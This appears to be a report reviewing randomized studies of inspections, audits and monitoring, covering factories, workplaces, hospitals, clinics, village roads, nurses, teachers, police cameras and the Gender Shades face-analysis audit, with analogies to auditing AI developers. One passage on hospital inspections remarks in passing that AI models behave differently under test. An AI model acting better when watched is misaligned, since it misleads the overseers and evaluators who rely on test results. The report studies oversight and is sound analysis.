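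The board's ordinary inspections did carry penalties, so an obvious way to strengthen enforcement was to inspect more often. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo and colleagues increased inspections at 480 of 960 plants between 2009 and 2011. Each of the 480 was guaranteed one visit a year, with a 66% chance of another in each following quarter. The extra inspection teams received a randomly drawn list of plants every morning, so officials could not choose which ones to visit. Inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.2 per plant per year.

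Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) explain in *Supplement to "The Value of Regulatory Discretion"* that the officials who decided on penalties did not know whether a report came from a plant in the treatment group. Using statistical checks, they also found that officials followed up similar findings in similar ways in both groups. The trial therefore changed how often the board inspected and which plants it inspected, but not how it responded to a given finding.

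In the board's records, the extra inspections more than doubled citations for breaking pollution limits and increased formal threats of closure. But they did not clearly increase the penalties that cost plants money, such as closures and power cuts, and plants in the treatment group spent no more on cleaning equipment.

An independent survey at the end found 61% of readings within the limits at control plants and about 65% at plants with extra inspections. If the inspections had no effect, a gap that large would still appear by chance about 9% of the time. Average pollution was 0.105 standard deviations lower at the plants with extra inspections, but this could also be chance, since the confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.27 to a rise of 0.06.

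The small gain in compliance seems to have come from plants only just over the limit. When the researchers redefined compliance as staying below two, five or ten times the limit, the effect nearly disappeared. The original gain also shrank to 2.5 points in an analysis that accounted for reminder letters, which the board had sent to a random set of plants shortly before the survey. The letters had no detectable effect.

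The explanation is that the extra visits mostly caught less extreme violators. In the first year, inspectors recorded readings above the limit at roughly twice as many treatment plants as control plants. But they found readings of more than five times the limit at 35 treatment plants and 33 control plants, and of more than ten times the limit at 10 treatment plants and 12 control plants. Since the board kept its serious penalties mostly for extreme polluters, the trial raised the chance of detection mainly for plants that were unlikely to face serious penalties if caught.

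### Targeted against random inspection

Duflo and colleagues conclude that officials used their discretion well. Direct evidence shows that officials knew something about which plants were polluting. The researchers never showed the board the readings from their final survey, but over the following year, control plants with readings of more than five times the limit received about 0.67 more inspections than those within it, compared with an average of 1.4 for all control plants. The difference remains after adjustment for a plant's industry, its size and the board's own recent readings, so officials must have been picking up other signs of pollution.

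The researchers' estimate that chosen inspections are three times as effective as random ones is less certain. The trial added random inspections to the chosen ones rather than replacing chosen inspections with an equal number of random ones, so the estimate depends on the model used in the simulation.

In the model, the board sees part of each plant's pollution and sends its inspectors where they will reduce pollution the most. Each plant weighs the cost of running its cleaning equipment against the penalties it expects. The researchers could not directly observe what a closure costs a plant, so they inferred it from how plants responded to the threat of closure. They assumed that new equipment costs every plant about $17,000.

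The model also assumes that a plant which runs its equipment cuts its pollution by a fixed proportion. Getting a very dirty plant to run its equipment therefore removes far more pollution than getting a fairly clean plant to do so, and this assumption favours targeting. If the dirtiest plants are dirty because their equipment works badly, targeting's advantage would be smaller than three to one. Diminishing returns may matter too, because the random visits came on top of the board's usual ones and a third visit to a plant probably reveals less than the first.

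The trial is stronger evidence for the direction of the claim than for its size. Random inspections are still useful for measuring how widespread a problem is, because officials who visit only the plants they suspect cannot tell how many violators they are missing. The trial's random visits showed that breaches of the limits were far more common than the board's own inspections had revealed, though most of the additional breaches were mild. A regulator that can punish only a few offenders will usually do better to aim its other visits at the worst ones.

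How well the board can target inspections depends on the information it has. Duflo and colleagues found that the board used its information well but that the information was poor, and they predicted that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The Surat monitors provided much better information, but no clear reduction in emissions followed. One possible reason is that the board had little time to use the information, since the site visits began only months before the final measurements. Greenstone and colleagues expected the board to use the live readings to choose which plants to inspect, but they had no inspection records to check whether it did.

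## Safety inspections of workplaces and hospitals

The extra inspections in India mostly caught factories whose violations were too mild to bring a serious penalty. In the United States, workplace safety violations typically bring a fine, so studies of American workplace inspections give better evidence on inspections backed by penalties. Hospital studies examine whether hospitals that score better on an inspector's checklist provide better care, and how staff behave while an inspector is watching.

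### Random inspections backed by fines

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect, and it could fine employers for violations its inspectors found. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Each control firm was in the same industry and part of the state as its inspected match, and if several firms qualified, it was the one closest in number of employees.

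After an inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the control firms (95% confidence interval 2% to 16%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8% to 40%). Both intervals are converted from the logarithms in the published paper. Costs could have fallen further than the number of injuries because inspections mainly prevented severe ones, but the difference may also be chance, since the two intervals overlap so much. The improvement seems to have lasted at least five years.

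American employers must keep a log of injuries, and inspectors often order them to keep it more completely, so an inspection can raise the number of recorded injuries even when it reduces the actual number. In testimony to Congress about the California study, Levine (2012) gave the example of very large manufacturing plants, whose reported injury rates more than doubled in the late 1980s after the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. The study used workers' compensation claims rather than these logs because an inspection does not change an employer's reasons for recording claims.

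Inspections are unlikely to have caused a substantial loss of jobs, a harm that critics attribute to workplace regulation. Employment at inspected firms rose by 2.7% relative to controls, with an interval from a fall of 0.5% to a rise of 5.8%. Payroll barely changed. The estimate for sales is much less precise and is consistent with a fall of 8%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of the controls.

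The study's design was weaker than that of a clinical trial, though Levine compared the two. The researchers never had the full list from which Cal/OSHA drew names, so they could not identify the firms that were on it but not drawn, and had to build a control group by matching instead. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the drawn firms they visited. For these reasons the US Department of Labor, in a review under the same title, classed the study as non-experimental and rated its causal evidence "moderate". The two groups had similar injury rates and trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

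The same three researchers later studied inspections assigned by a true lottery. Each year federal OSHA listed the workplaces with the highest injury rates, and when a local office could not inspect its whole list, software randomly chose which ones it would visit. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that funded the work, reports that in the researchers' preplanned analysis of 13,251 workplaces, those chosen by the lottery had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

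In the published paper, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) estimate a larger effect, with each inspection leading to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. Some of the gap arises because the lottery did not fully determine which workplaces were inspected. Four years after a draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the chosen workplaces and 28% of the others, according to their online appendix. If the lottery changed whether a workplace was inspected in only about half of cases, an average fall of 3% implies a fall of roughly 6% from an inspection. The rest of the gap must come from the longer follow-up or other differences in the analysis.

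The federal study also had to rely on injuries that employers reported themselves. An inspection could raise the number of reported injuries by improving record-keeping, or lower it if employers reported fewer injuries to avoid another visit. The researchers focused on injuries that kept people off work because these are harder to leave out of the records.

The two studies suggest that a workplace inspection backed by fines prevents between a few percent and a tenth of injuries. Even the cautious federal estimate amounts to 0.8 serious injuries prevented per inspection. Arnold Ventures puts the cost to OSHA at about $3,400 per inspection, not counting what employers spent on repairs and fines. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to choose the workplaces where an inspection would help most, and nearly as many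 by choosing those with the most predicted injuries.

### Publicity that reaches other firms

Neither lottery measures how inspections affect uninspected firms. An employer who hears about a neighbour's fine may fix the same hazard in their own workplace. Economists call this general deterrence, while specific deterrence is the effect on the penalised firm. If some control firms in California reacted this way, the comparison understates the total benefit of inspections.

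In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about employers with serious violations. It sent them to local media and trade publications when fines were at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. The cutoff created a natural experiment. Plants fined just above and just below it are probably much alike, but only those above it get a press release, so a difference in how other employers later behave is probably due to the publicity. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) found that other facilities complied substantially better and had fewer injuries after a press release. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

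Each press release depended on an inspector finding violations bad enough for a large fine, so that comparison does not mean that press releases could replace inspections. Publicity multiplied the effect of an inspection by raising F, the loss from a bad finding in the deterrence condition, for every employer who could imagine being the next one in the newspaper.

The effect also depended on the audience. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers were trying to avoid costly reactions from their own workers. The decline of unions and local newspapers might therefore weaken the effect, a point raised in an American Economic Association interview with Johnson. Publishing poor AI audit results would probably work only if they reached a similar audience, such as employees or large customers who can penalize the developer.

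### Better scores without better wards

Hospital accreditation is a form of audit in which an outside body checks a hospital against published standards and certifies it if it meets enough of them. In 1998 the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal hired a non-profit accreditor, COHSASA, to work with its public hospitals. Salmon, Heavens and colleagues (2003) used the rollout for a randomized trial, reported in *The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care*. They selected 20 of the province's 53 acute hospitals and randomly assigned ten to start the program at once and ten to wait about two years.

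COHSASA measured each hospital against about 6,000 criteria, reported the failings and also helped staff to fix them. A separate team then did the final audit. The only penalty for failing was not having the certificate.

The accreditation group improved substantially on the accreditor's own standards. Its average score rose from 48% to 78%, while the control group's stayed at 43%. On 424 criteria that COHSASA considered critical, the accreditation group rose from 38% to 76% and the control group from 37% to 38%.

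A separate research team scored eight quality indicators from 0 to 100. South African and American experts had chosen the indicators.

| Indicator | Change, accreditation group | Change, control group | Difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses' view of quality | +1.5 | −4.2 | +5.7 | 0.03 |
| Patient satisfaction | +4.6 | +3.1 | +1.5 | 0.48 |
| Explaining medicines to patients | +0.2 | −1.5 | +1.7 | 0.40 |
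| Finding medical records | −7.9 | −11.0 | +3.1 | 0.49 |
| Completeness of medical records | +2.0 | −3.7 | +5.7 | 0.11 |
| Completeness of surgical notes | +2.5 | +4.4 | −1.9 | 0.49 |
| Labelling of drugs on wards | +15.8 | +4.0 | +11.8 | 0.11 |
| Sanitation | +3.1 | +5.5 | −2.4 | 0.64 |

Only the nurses' opinions improved by more than chance would easily explain, and this is weak evidence that the program had an effect. If the program had no effect and the eight tests were independent, there would still be about a one in five chance that at least one test gave a p-value of 0.03 or lower.

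The gap between inspection scores and ward conditions was largest for hygiene. The accreditation group's infection control score rose from 45% to 88%, but the share of wards with soap rose only from 42% to 44%. Its housekeeping score rose from 37% to 73%, while the share of wards with clean toilets rose by 6 percentage points, compared with 13 in the control group.

COHSASA's standards mostly required hospitals to set up systems, such as training programs, risk monitoring and infection control procedures. A hospital can write an infection control procedure even if it can't afford soap. Salmon and colleagues did not analyse the criteria one by one, but they suspect that hospitals began with the standards that did not require doctors to change their habits, such as writing job descriptions and posting instructions.

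The trial's size and timing were weaknesses. The researchers based its size on an expected rise of about 25 points in the accreditor's scores, so it could easily miss smaller changes in the indicators. The indicator team started on average ten months after COHSASA's first survey of the accreditation group, so its first measurement would already include any early improvement. The team measured again only nine months later. COHSASA's chief executive and two co-authors raised the timing problem in a published commentary, and their criticism was reasonable, although two of the three worked for the accreditor.

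One way around the late start is to compare the two randomly assigned groups at the end, ignoring how much each changed. At that point the accreditation group labelled 82% of ward drugs properly and the control group 50%, so the program may well have improved labelling before the first measurement. With ten hospitals in each group, the difference could also be due to chance. On sanitation, the accreditation group finished only 7 points ahead (63 against 56), even though it was 46 points ahead on the accreditor's infection-control standards. The late start cannot explain why its lead was so much smaller on sanitation.

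Scores on an auditor's own checklist measure process, so they cannot show whether patients are safer. The graders may not be neutral either. COHSASA coached the accreditation group, hired the outside surveyors who graded it at the end, and used its own surveyors to grade the control group. Anyone relying only on COHSASA's scores would have concluded that critical failings fell by more than half. Similarly, an AI developer's score on a list of required documents could go up while its model stays the same.

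Even the independent indicators mostly measured how hospitals delivered care rather than what happened to patients. The researchers had planned to count newborn deaths and infections after surgery, but hospitals recorded them too inconsistently for the counts to be usable.

### The week the inspectors come

Deaths are easier to count in the United States because Medicare, the public insurance program for older people, keeps records of its patients. The Joint Commission, the main American hospital accreditor, inspects hospitals without warning every 18 to 36 months. A hospital that does badly can lose its accreditation or damage its reputation, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital patient mortality drops during Joint Commission surveys, study finds*.

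*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted during an inspection with patients admitted to the same hospitals in the three weeks before and the three weeks after. The data covered 1,984 hospitals from 2008 to 2012, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*. The hospitals did not know the date in advance, so they could not schedule easier cases for that week, and the number of admissions did not change significantly during the inspections.

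Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks, or roughly one fewer death for every 550 admissions. In major teaching hospitals, the rate was 5.93% during inspections and 6.41% in other weeks. After adjustment, that difference was 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small.

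Nobody knows what the staff did differently during inspections. Barnett and colleagues found no significant change in length of stay or in their secondary outcomes. Preventable pressure ulcers and non-fatal cardiac arrests were about as common as usual, according to Medical Xpress' *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (2017). Miller explains in *Under Scrutiny* that the fall in deaths does not seem to come from the things inspectors look at, such as hospital infections, and that the researchers' best guess is that doctors and nurses were more alert. This is plausible, but the mechanism has not been measured.

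If the effect is real, being watched can save lives even when the inspectors are checking something else. The benefit also seems short-lived, since the comparison weeks included the three weeks after the inspectors left. The study cannot detect any lasting benefit of accreditation, because a hospital that is always a little more careful in case inspectors come would be more careful in the comparison weeks too.

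Unannounced inspections prevent hospital staff from preparing, but staff still change what they do once the visit begins. Audit reports based on what inspectors observe will therefore tend to make a hospital look better than it is in a normal week. The same problem arises with AI models that behave differently under test. Records that accumulate when no inspector is present, such as death records or compensation claims, avoid this bias.

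### Inspections backed by closure in Kenya

Trials of inspection in health care are rare. *Randomized Regulation* (Bedoya, Das and Dolinger, 2022) reports that two systematic reviews, from 2011 and 2016, found only two studies that met their criteria. One was the KwaZulu-Natal trial, and in both studies inspections came with extra support instead of sanctions. Bedoya and colleagues ran a much larger trial with Kenya's Ministry of Health, in which inspectors offered no money or equipment but could have a clinic closed.

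The trial covered all 1,348 health facilities that the researchers could find in three counties, from one-room clinics to hospitals. Closing one clinic sends its patients to others nearby, so the researchers grouped the facilities into 273 local markets and randomly assigned whole markets instead of single facilities. In 90 markets, inspectors visited every facility. In another 96, they also posted a report card with a grade from A to D in a prominent place, such as the waiting area. The remaining 87 kept the old system, under which inspectors visited about 4% of facilities a year.

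Inspectors used a checklist of 471 items, and the score determined what happened next.

| Share of maximum score | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 10% or less, or no valid licence | Immediate closure |
| 11–40% | New inspection after 3 months; closure if still in the same band at the third inspection |
| 41–60% | New inspection after 6 months; same threat of closure |
| 61–75% | New inspection after 12 months; no threat of closure |
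| Above 75% | New inspection after 24 months; no threat of closure |

The research team scored the facilities itself three to eight months after the inspections ended. Facilities in control markets averaged 35.5%, and those in inspected markets averaged 5.2 points higher (95% confidence interval about 3.5 to 6.8). This is a clear improvement, equal to 0.49 standard deviations, but it left the average facility in inspected markets close to the bottom of the 41–60% band. Private facilities gained 6.3 points and public ones 2.8.

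Since the measure was again the inspectors' own checklist, the researchers checked whether the gains were cosmetic. A clinic that only wanted a better score could have printed and posted written procedures, which counted as much as some expensive items. The average facility would have gained 34 points and escaped the threat of closure by meeting all the cheapest items, but few did this. Compliance rose by 7.2 points for equipment and 6.3 for infrastructure, but by only 3.5 for written procedures, although that was the largest relative rise because hardly any clinics had them before. Much of the improvement was therefore in visible, physical things that cost money.

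Staff behaviour changed much less. Bedoya and colleagues watched more than 19,000 interactions between staff and patients to see whether staff followed infection-control practices that the checklist did not score. Before the trial, staff cleaned their hands only 2% of the times they should have. The researchers found no significant change in these practices after adjusting for the number of statistical tests they had run. They reasonably take this as reassurance that clinics did not neglect unlisted tasks, but it also means that nobody has shown that the inspections made the care itself safer.

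The trial could not measure infections or deaths because Kenya's records are too incomplete. The researchers calculated that it would take more than a billion patients in each group to detect an effect on deaths large enough to justify the cost.

The government closed 24% of the private facilities in the inspected markets at some point, most of them unlicensed. But closures that were supposed to happen within a day took 70 days on average, and many clinics later reopened without a licence. Closures explain little of the improvement. When facilities are weighted by their number of patients, 87% of the gain came from those that stayed open and got better.

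Facilities with a low predicted risk of closure improved at least as much as those with a high risk. They gained 7.6 points, compared with 5.5, a difference that could be due to chance. Bedoya and colleagues suggest that good clinics invested to stay ahead of rivals that were catching up. A simpler possibility is that managers overestimated their risk, since the rules were new and 97% of facilities had started out with scores low enough to face a warning or worse.

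Scores rose by 5.4 points with inspections alone and by 4.9 with inspections and report cards, so the cards added nothing. The share of patients who noticed a card was only about 8 percentage points higher in the markets that had them, despite 65,000 leaflets explaining the results, so the cards gave clinics little reason to fear losing patients.

Every market with inspections also faced the threat of closure, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the threat from that of the visits. The best available comparison is SafeCare, a program that used mentoring and supervision instead of sanctions to improve patient safety. In Nigeria, it had no detectable effect after a year. In Tanzania, it raised scores by 4.4 points at more than $8,000 per facility. Inspections in Kenya raised scores at similar private and non-profit clinics by 8.8 points. Bedoya and colleagues put the cost of these inspections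 at about $500 per facility in the trial and $300 in a national program. SafeCare cost far more and achieved less, though the countries and clinics also differ.

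## Watching public employees: village roads, clinics and police

Studies of public employees come closer than the Kenyan trial to separating the effect of being watched from the effect of a penalty. In one Indian district, a charity kept recording nurses' attendance for months after their supervisors had largely stopped penalising absence. In Washington, a lottery gave some police officers cameras without adding new penalties for misconduct. An earlier trial in Indonesia tested two kinds of monitor, government auditors and villagers.

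### Digging up the road

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. A typical project cost about $8,900, which came from a national program funded by a World Bank loan. In each village, an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by billing for rocks that never arrived, or for the wages of villagers who had worked for free.

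Government auditors normally visited about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages chosen by lottery, the project team learned before construction began that auditors would certainly come. The auditors would check the books, inspect the road and read their findings aloud at an open village meeting. Village officials were rarely prosecuted, but those found to have stolen money often had to return it in public.

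Olken measured theft independently of the auditors, in every village.

1. Engineers dug ten square holes, 40 centimetres a side, at random points in the road and measured the sand, rock and gravel in each. Multiplying by the road's length and width gave the total quantities.
2. Surveyors collected local prices from suppliers and recent buyers, and asked workers what they had earned and which jobs they had done unpaid.
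3. Olken combined these into an estimate of what the road had really cost and subtracted it from what the village said it had spent. The difference is missing spending.

Honest builders lose some material too, for example when sand blows off a truck. To allow for this, the researchers built four 60-metre test roads, measured everything that went into them, and later dug them up in the same way. An error in this adjustment would change the estimated level of theft but affect the comparison between villages much less. Nobody told the villagers about the engineers' survey until the engineers arrived, so they had no reason to prepare for it.

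Missing spending on the roads averaged 27.7% without the promised audit and 19.2% with it. That is a fall of 8.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 17. Including culverts and other side projects, the fall is 9.1 points, with an interval from 0.7 to 17.5. One adjusted analysis of the roads alone, which in effect dropped about a quarter of the comparison groups, gives a fall of only 4.8 points. Olken's summary figure of about eight points, or 30% of the original level, is a fair reading of these estimates, but the true effect could be much smaller. Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by an estimated $468.

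The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than anything the auditors did on site. The engineers took their measurements before the final round of audits, and villages already audited once during construction did no better than villages still waiting for their first audit.

Even so, almost a fifth of the money went missing in villages that knew they would be audited. The auditors found problems in 90% of these villages, but mostly in the paperwork. Half the villages had kept their daily ledger incorrectly, for instance, and 38% had not followed the purchasing rules. Such findings are suspicious but don't prove theft. In terms of the deterrence condition, the chance of a visit rose to 100%, but the chance that it would lead to a penalty stayed low. The audits worked best where a penalty could come soon. In villages whose head faced re-election within two years, Olken estimates that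 missing spending fell to about 6%.

The auditors did not examine who got the jobs, and hiring of relatives went up. In audited villages, relatives of village officials were 8 percentage points more likely to have paid work on the road, and relatives of the project's head were 14 points more likely. The average for all households was 30%. Officials' relatives were also more likely to hold the better-paid skilled jobs, which looks more like favouritism than an attempt by officials who feared an audit to hire workers they could trust.

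### Inviting the neighbours

The researchers used a separate lottery to test monitoring by villagers. The project team had to account for its spending at three public meetings and received the next instalment only if the meeting approved. Few ordinary villagers came, because Javanese custom makes it rude to attend uninvited and the village head normally issued the invitations. In about 400 villages, the researchers sent 300 or 500 invitations before each meeting. In half of these villages, they attached an anonymous comment form and had someone read out a summary of the replies.

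Attendance rose by about 40%, but only 3% of meetings resulted in a serious response, such as replacing a supplier or demanding money back. The comment forms raised that share by 1.5 percentage points, but the invitations alone did not raise it.

With the invitations, missing spending fell by 1.5 to 3 points, which could easily be chance. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 9 points to a rise of 5, so it includes an effect as large as the one Olken found for audits. The trial is therefore less decisive than it is often taken to be as evidence that monitoring by auditors works and monitoring by villagers doesn't.

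The averages also hide that invitations and comment forms each worked only in some cases. Invitations cut missing wages by 14 to 22 points but did not reduce missing materials. Olken's explanation is that a worker who demands unpaid wages keeps the money, while a villager who demands more gravel shares the benefit with about 2,500 other adults. The comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 points when schoolchildren took them home, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads handed them out. Replies collected through the heads were also more favourable, although more money was missing in those villages. The heads had probably picked people who would approve, much as factories in Gujarat had picked their own auditors.

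### The nurses' exempt days

Government health centres in Rajasthan's Udaipur district were closed 56% of the time in a 2003 survey, mostly because the nurse had not come. Seva Mandir, a local charity, agreed with the government to record attendance at randomly chosen centres. Nurses there had to stamp a register three times a day with a machine that printed the date and time. In *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008) checked the results through unannounced visits.

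The charity collected the records, but the government paid the nurses and decided on penalties. From February 2006, a nurse who missed more than half the monitored days in a month was to lose pay for every recorded absence. A nurse who did so in a second month was to be suspended.

The scheme raised attendance at first, but the gain did not last. At centres with a single nurse, the charity monitored attendance on Mondays. Between May and October 2006, 59% of monitored nurses were present on Mondays, compared with 30% of unmonitored nurses. This comparison is imprecise because few of the early visits to unmonitored centres fell on a Monday. Over all days of the week, the estimated gain was 24 percentage points, with an interval from 6 to 43. From November 2006 to June 2007, Monday attendance was 43% in both groups. At centres with a second nurse, whom the charity monitored three days a week,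 the gain lasted longer but had also disappeared by July 2007.

The official records showed no matching rise in absence. Nurses instead claimed more "exempt days", days when duties elsewhere excused them from stamping. Only their supervisors at the larger health centres could approve them. The number of official meetings had not increased, but nurses reported more surveys and immunisation work in the villages, which nobody could check. Nurses also reported more broken machines, some of which looked as though someone had thrown them at a wall. A nurse with a broken machine did not have to stamp until she met the charity's staff to have it repaired or replaced, and she could delay that meeting by staying away.

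Banerjee and colleagues blame the health administration, which received graphs showing the growth in exempt days and did nothing. Health officials could hardly refuse a scheme that the head of the district had wanted, but they also had to face the nurses' complaints, so they satisfied both sides by excusing absences. Villagers put little pressure on them because most had already turned to private healers. Even while attendance was high, the centres treated no more patients than before and had, on average, fewer than one patient there at any given time.

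The decay is good evidence that recording attendance does little once absence is no longer penalized. The test is imperfect because the penalties did not lapse at randomly assigned times, and because broken machines had also stopped some of the monitoring.

### Teachers paid by the photograph

Seva Mandir had already run a more successful scheme in its own single-teacher village schools. For *Incentives Work* (Duflo, Hanna and Ryan, 2010), the charity gave cameras to 57 randomly chosen schools from September 2003, while 56 others carried on as before. A pupil photographed the teacher and the class at the start and end of each day. A day counted if the two pictures were at least five hours apart and showed at least eight children.

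In the schools with cameras, pay depended on the photographs. A teacher earned 500 rupees a month for up to ten days' attendance and 50 rupees for each further day. Teachers in the other schools earned a flat 1,000 rupees a month and received the usual reminders that they could lose their jobs for absence, though the charity dismissed nobody during the study.

| Group and period | Present, monitored | Present, not monitored |
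|---|---|---|
| Nurses, May–October 2006 | 59% | 30% |
| Nurses, November 2006–June 2007 | 43% | 43% |
| Teachers, first 30 months | 79% | 58% |
| Teachers, September 2006–September 2007 | 72% | 61% |

(The nurses' figures are for monitored days at centres with one nurse.)

The teachers' gain shrank by about half over four years. Their pupils' test scores were 0.17 standard deviations higher after a year. One likely reason for the difference between the two schemes is that the charity both kept the teachers' records and paid their salaries, so no supervisor could stop an absence from reducing a teacher's pay. The teachers were also on short contracts and had less power to resist than government nurses.

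Seva Mandir introduced the photographs and the new pay rule together. A third group of schools, with cameras but flat pay, would have been the cleanest way to separate their effects. Seva Mandir could not arrange one, so Duflo and colleagues used two indirect methods.

The first relied on the pay rule's monthly reset. A teacher who has worked only five days by the 21st can't get past ten that month, so working the remaining days earns no extra pay, although the camera still records them. The count restarts on the first of the next month, and the incentive returns. These teachers were about 46 percentage points more likely to work once the new month began. Teachers who had already passed ten days showed no such increase. Fear of having absences recorded would produce this pattern only if that fear also reset each month, but the charity judged teachers over a year or more, according to its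 head of education.

That test shows that pay mattered, but it doesn't rule out an effect from monitoring itself. The researchers' second method was to build a model in which a teacher decides each morning whether to work, weighing the value of a day off against what working would add to that month's pay. They fitted the model to the daily records from the schools with cameras, then set the bonus to zero and calculated how often the same teachers would have come to work. If the cameras had an effect of their own, these teachers should still have come more often than those without cameras. The model predicted 12.9 days a month, exactly the average in the schools without cameras, compared with about 17 days under the bonus.

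This suggests that the money explains the whole improvement. But the match depends on the version of the model. The simplest version predicted 1.3 days a month without the bonus, which is not credible. The versions that matched allow for absences that come in runs, as in illness, and for lasting differences between teachers. Both features are sensible, but a trial with a cameras-only group would have been more convincing. The result also covers only the effect of adding daily photographs, because the charity already made occasional visits to all the teachers.

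### Police cameras in Washington

Many American police departments bought body-worn cameras hoping that officers would behave better when filmed. The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC, let researchers assign cameras to officers by lottery. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock) covers 2,224 officers, 1,189 with cameras and 1,035 without. The researchers followed each police district for about seven months after its cameras arrived in 2015 or 2016. The intervention consisted only of monitoring, though the footage could serve as evidence under existing disciplinary rules.

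The researchers found no clear effect on any outcome, including arrests, traffic tickets and court results. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating the Effects of Police Body-Worn Cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock, 2017), also gives the rates among officers without cameras.

| Outcome, per 1,000 officers a year | Without cameras | Effect of cameras | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
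| Uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 |
| Complaints from the public | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 |
| Arrests for disorderly conduct | 1,417 | −128 | −671 to +416 |

The trial could easily have missed a true change of 12% in the use of force, although Yokum and colleagues say it was large enough to detect small effects. The results still make it unlikely that the use of force fell by much more than 12%, or complaints by much more than 9%. The two groups looked alike throughout the first 90 days, so there was no early improvement that later wore off.

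Officers may behave the same with cameras because they forget them or have no attention to spare for them in a confrontation. Washington may have had less to gain than other cities, after years of reform under federal oversight that ended in 2008. The researchers also found no effect at night, when fewer other cameras can record what happens. That is evidence against a third explanation, that bystanders' phones and security cameras were already influencing officers as much as filming can.

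Spillover is a more serious possibility, because officers without cameras often worked beside colleagues who had them. About a third of calls involved only officers with cameras, a third only officers without, and a third a mixture. An officer without a camera therefore had a colleague's camera nearby on roughly half of their calls. If a colleague's camera restrains an officer as much as their own, the trial measured only about half the true effect, and the largest plausible fall in force rises from 12% to about 24%. But if the cameras had improved everyone's behaviour, both groups' records should have changed when the cameras arrived, and neither changed noticeably.

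Officers also report their own use of force, and a camera could make them report incidents they would once have left out. The extra reports would hide a real fall in the use of force. Yokum and colleagues think it implausible that a large fall in unreported force would leave the reported figures almost unchanged.

Perhaps hardly anyone watches the footage. The researchers did not test this, but their figures make it plausible. An officer with a camera uploaded about 665 videos a year, averaging just over 11 minutes. For all 1,189 officers that comes to about 145,000 hours a year, which would take about 70 people working full time to watch. If supervisors open a recording only after a complaint, the camera adds little risk of getting caught for misconduct that nobody complains about. An AI developer that stores logs of everything its models do has the same problem unless someone, or another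 AI system, reads them.

Results elsewhere have been mixed. *Wearing body cameras increases assaults against officers* reports on a series of trials in Britain and the United States in which force rose at some sites and fell at others, with no overall reduction. *Body cameras may have little effect on police and citizen behaviors* (2020) describes a review of 30 studies that found no consistent effect on force. Complaints did fall, but the reviewers could not tell whether officers had behaved better or people had become less willing to complain. Good studies of other police reforms are also scarce. AIR's more recent synthesis, *Effectiveness of Reform Efforts Focused on Police Use of Force and Complaints*, covers reforms ranging from cameras to court rulings but includes only 18 studies, half of them randomized.

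The 30-study review found that police may use less force when departments limit officers' freedom to switch cameras on and off, according to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance. That would fit with the results in Rajasthan, where nurses could escape monitoring by leaving a machine broken. But freedom to switch cameras off cannot explain the result in Washington, where officers had to start recording as soon as a call came in and almost always seem to have done so.

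## Telling companies about their faults: face-analysis software and website notices

A technology company may not know that its software fails for some people, and a website owner may not know that one of the site's settings breaks the law. Telling them could be enough to get the fault fixed. The best-known AI example is a 2018 audit of face-analysis software. Stronger evidence comes from experiments in which researchers wrote to thousands of randomly chosen website operators.

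### The Gender Shades audit

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested whether commercial software could tell if a photographed face was male or female. It used official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and a dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In spring 2017, products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) mislabelled at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but 21% to 35% of darker-skinned women.

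The companies received the results privately on 19 December 2017, along with the publication date. The New York Times named the companies on 9 February 2018. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and added two companies (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019).

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
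| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |

About 270 of the portraits show darker-skinned women, so an error rate near 30% is uncertain by roughly five or six percentage points either way. The improvements at the three named companies are much too large to be due to chance in which portraits were chosen.

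### Did naming the companies cause the improvement?

IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is the best evidence that it mattered. Errors also fell most for the group the audit had highlighted, but this is weaker evidence because errors for lighter-skinned men had almost no room to fall.

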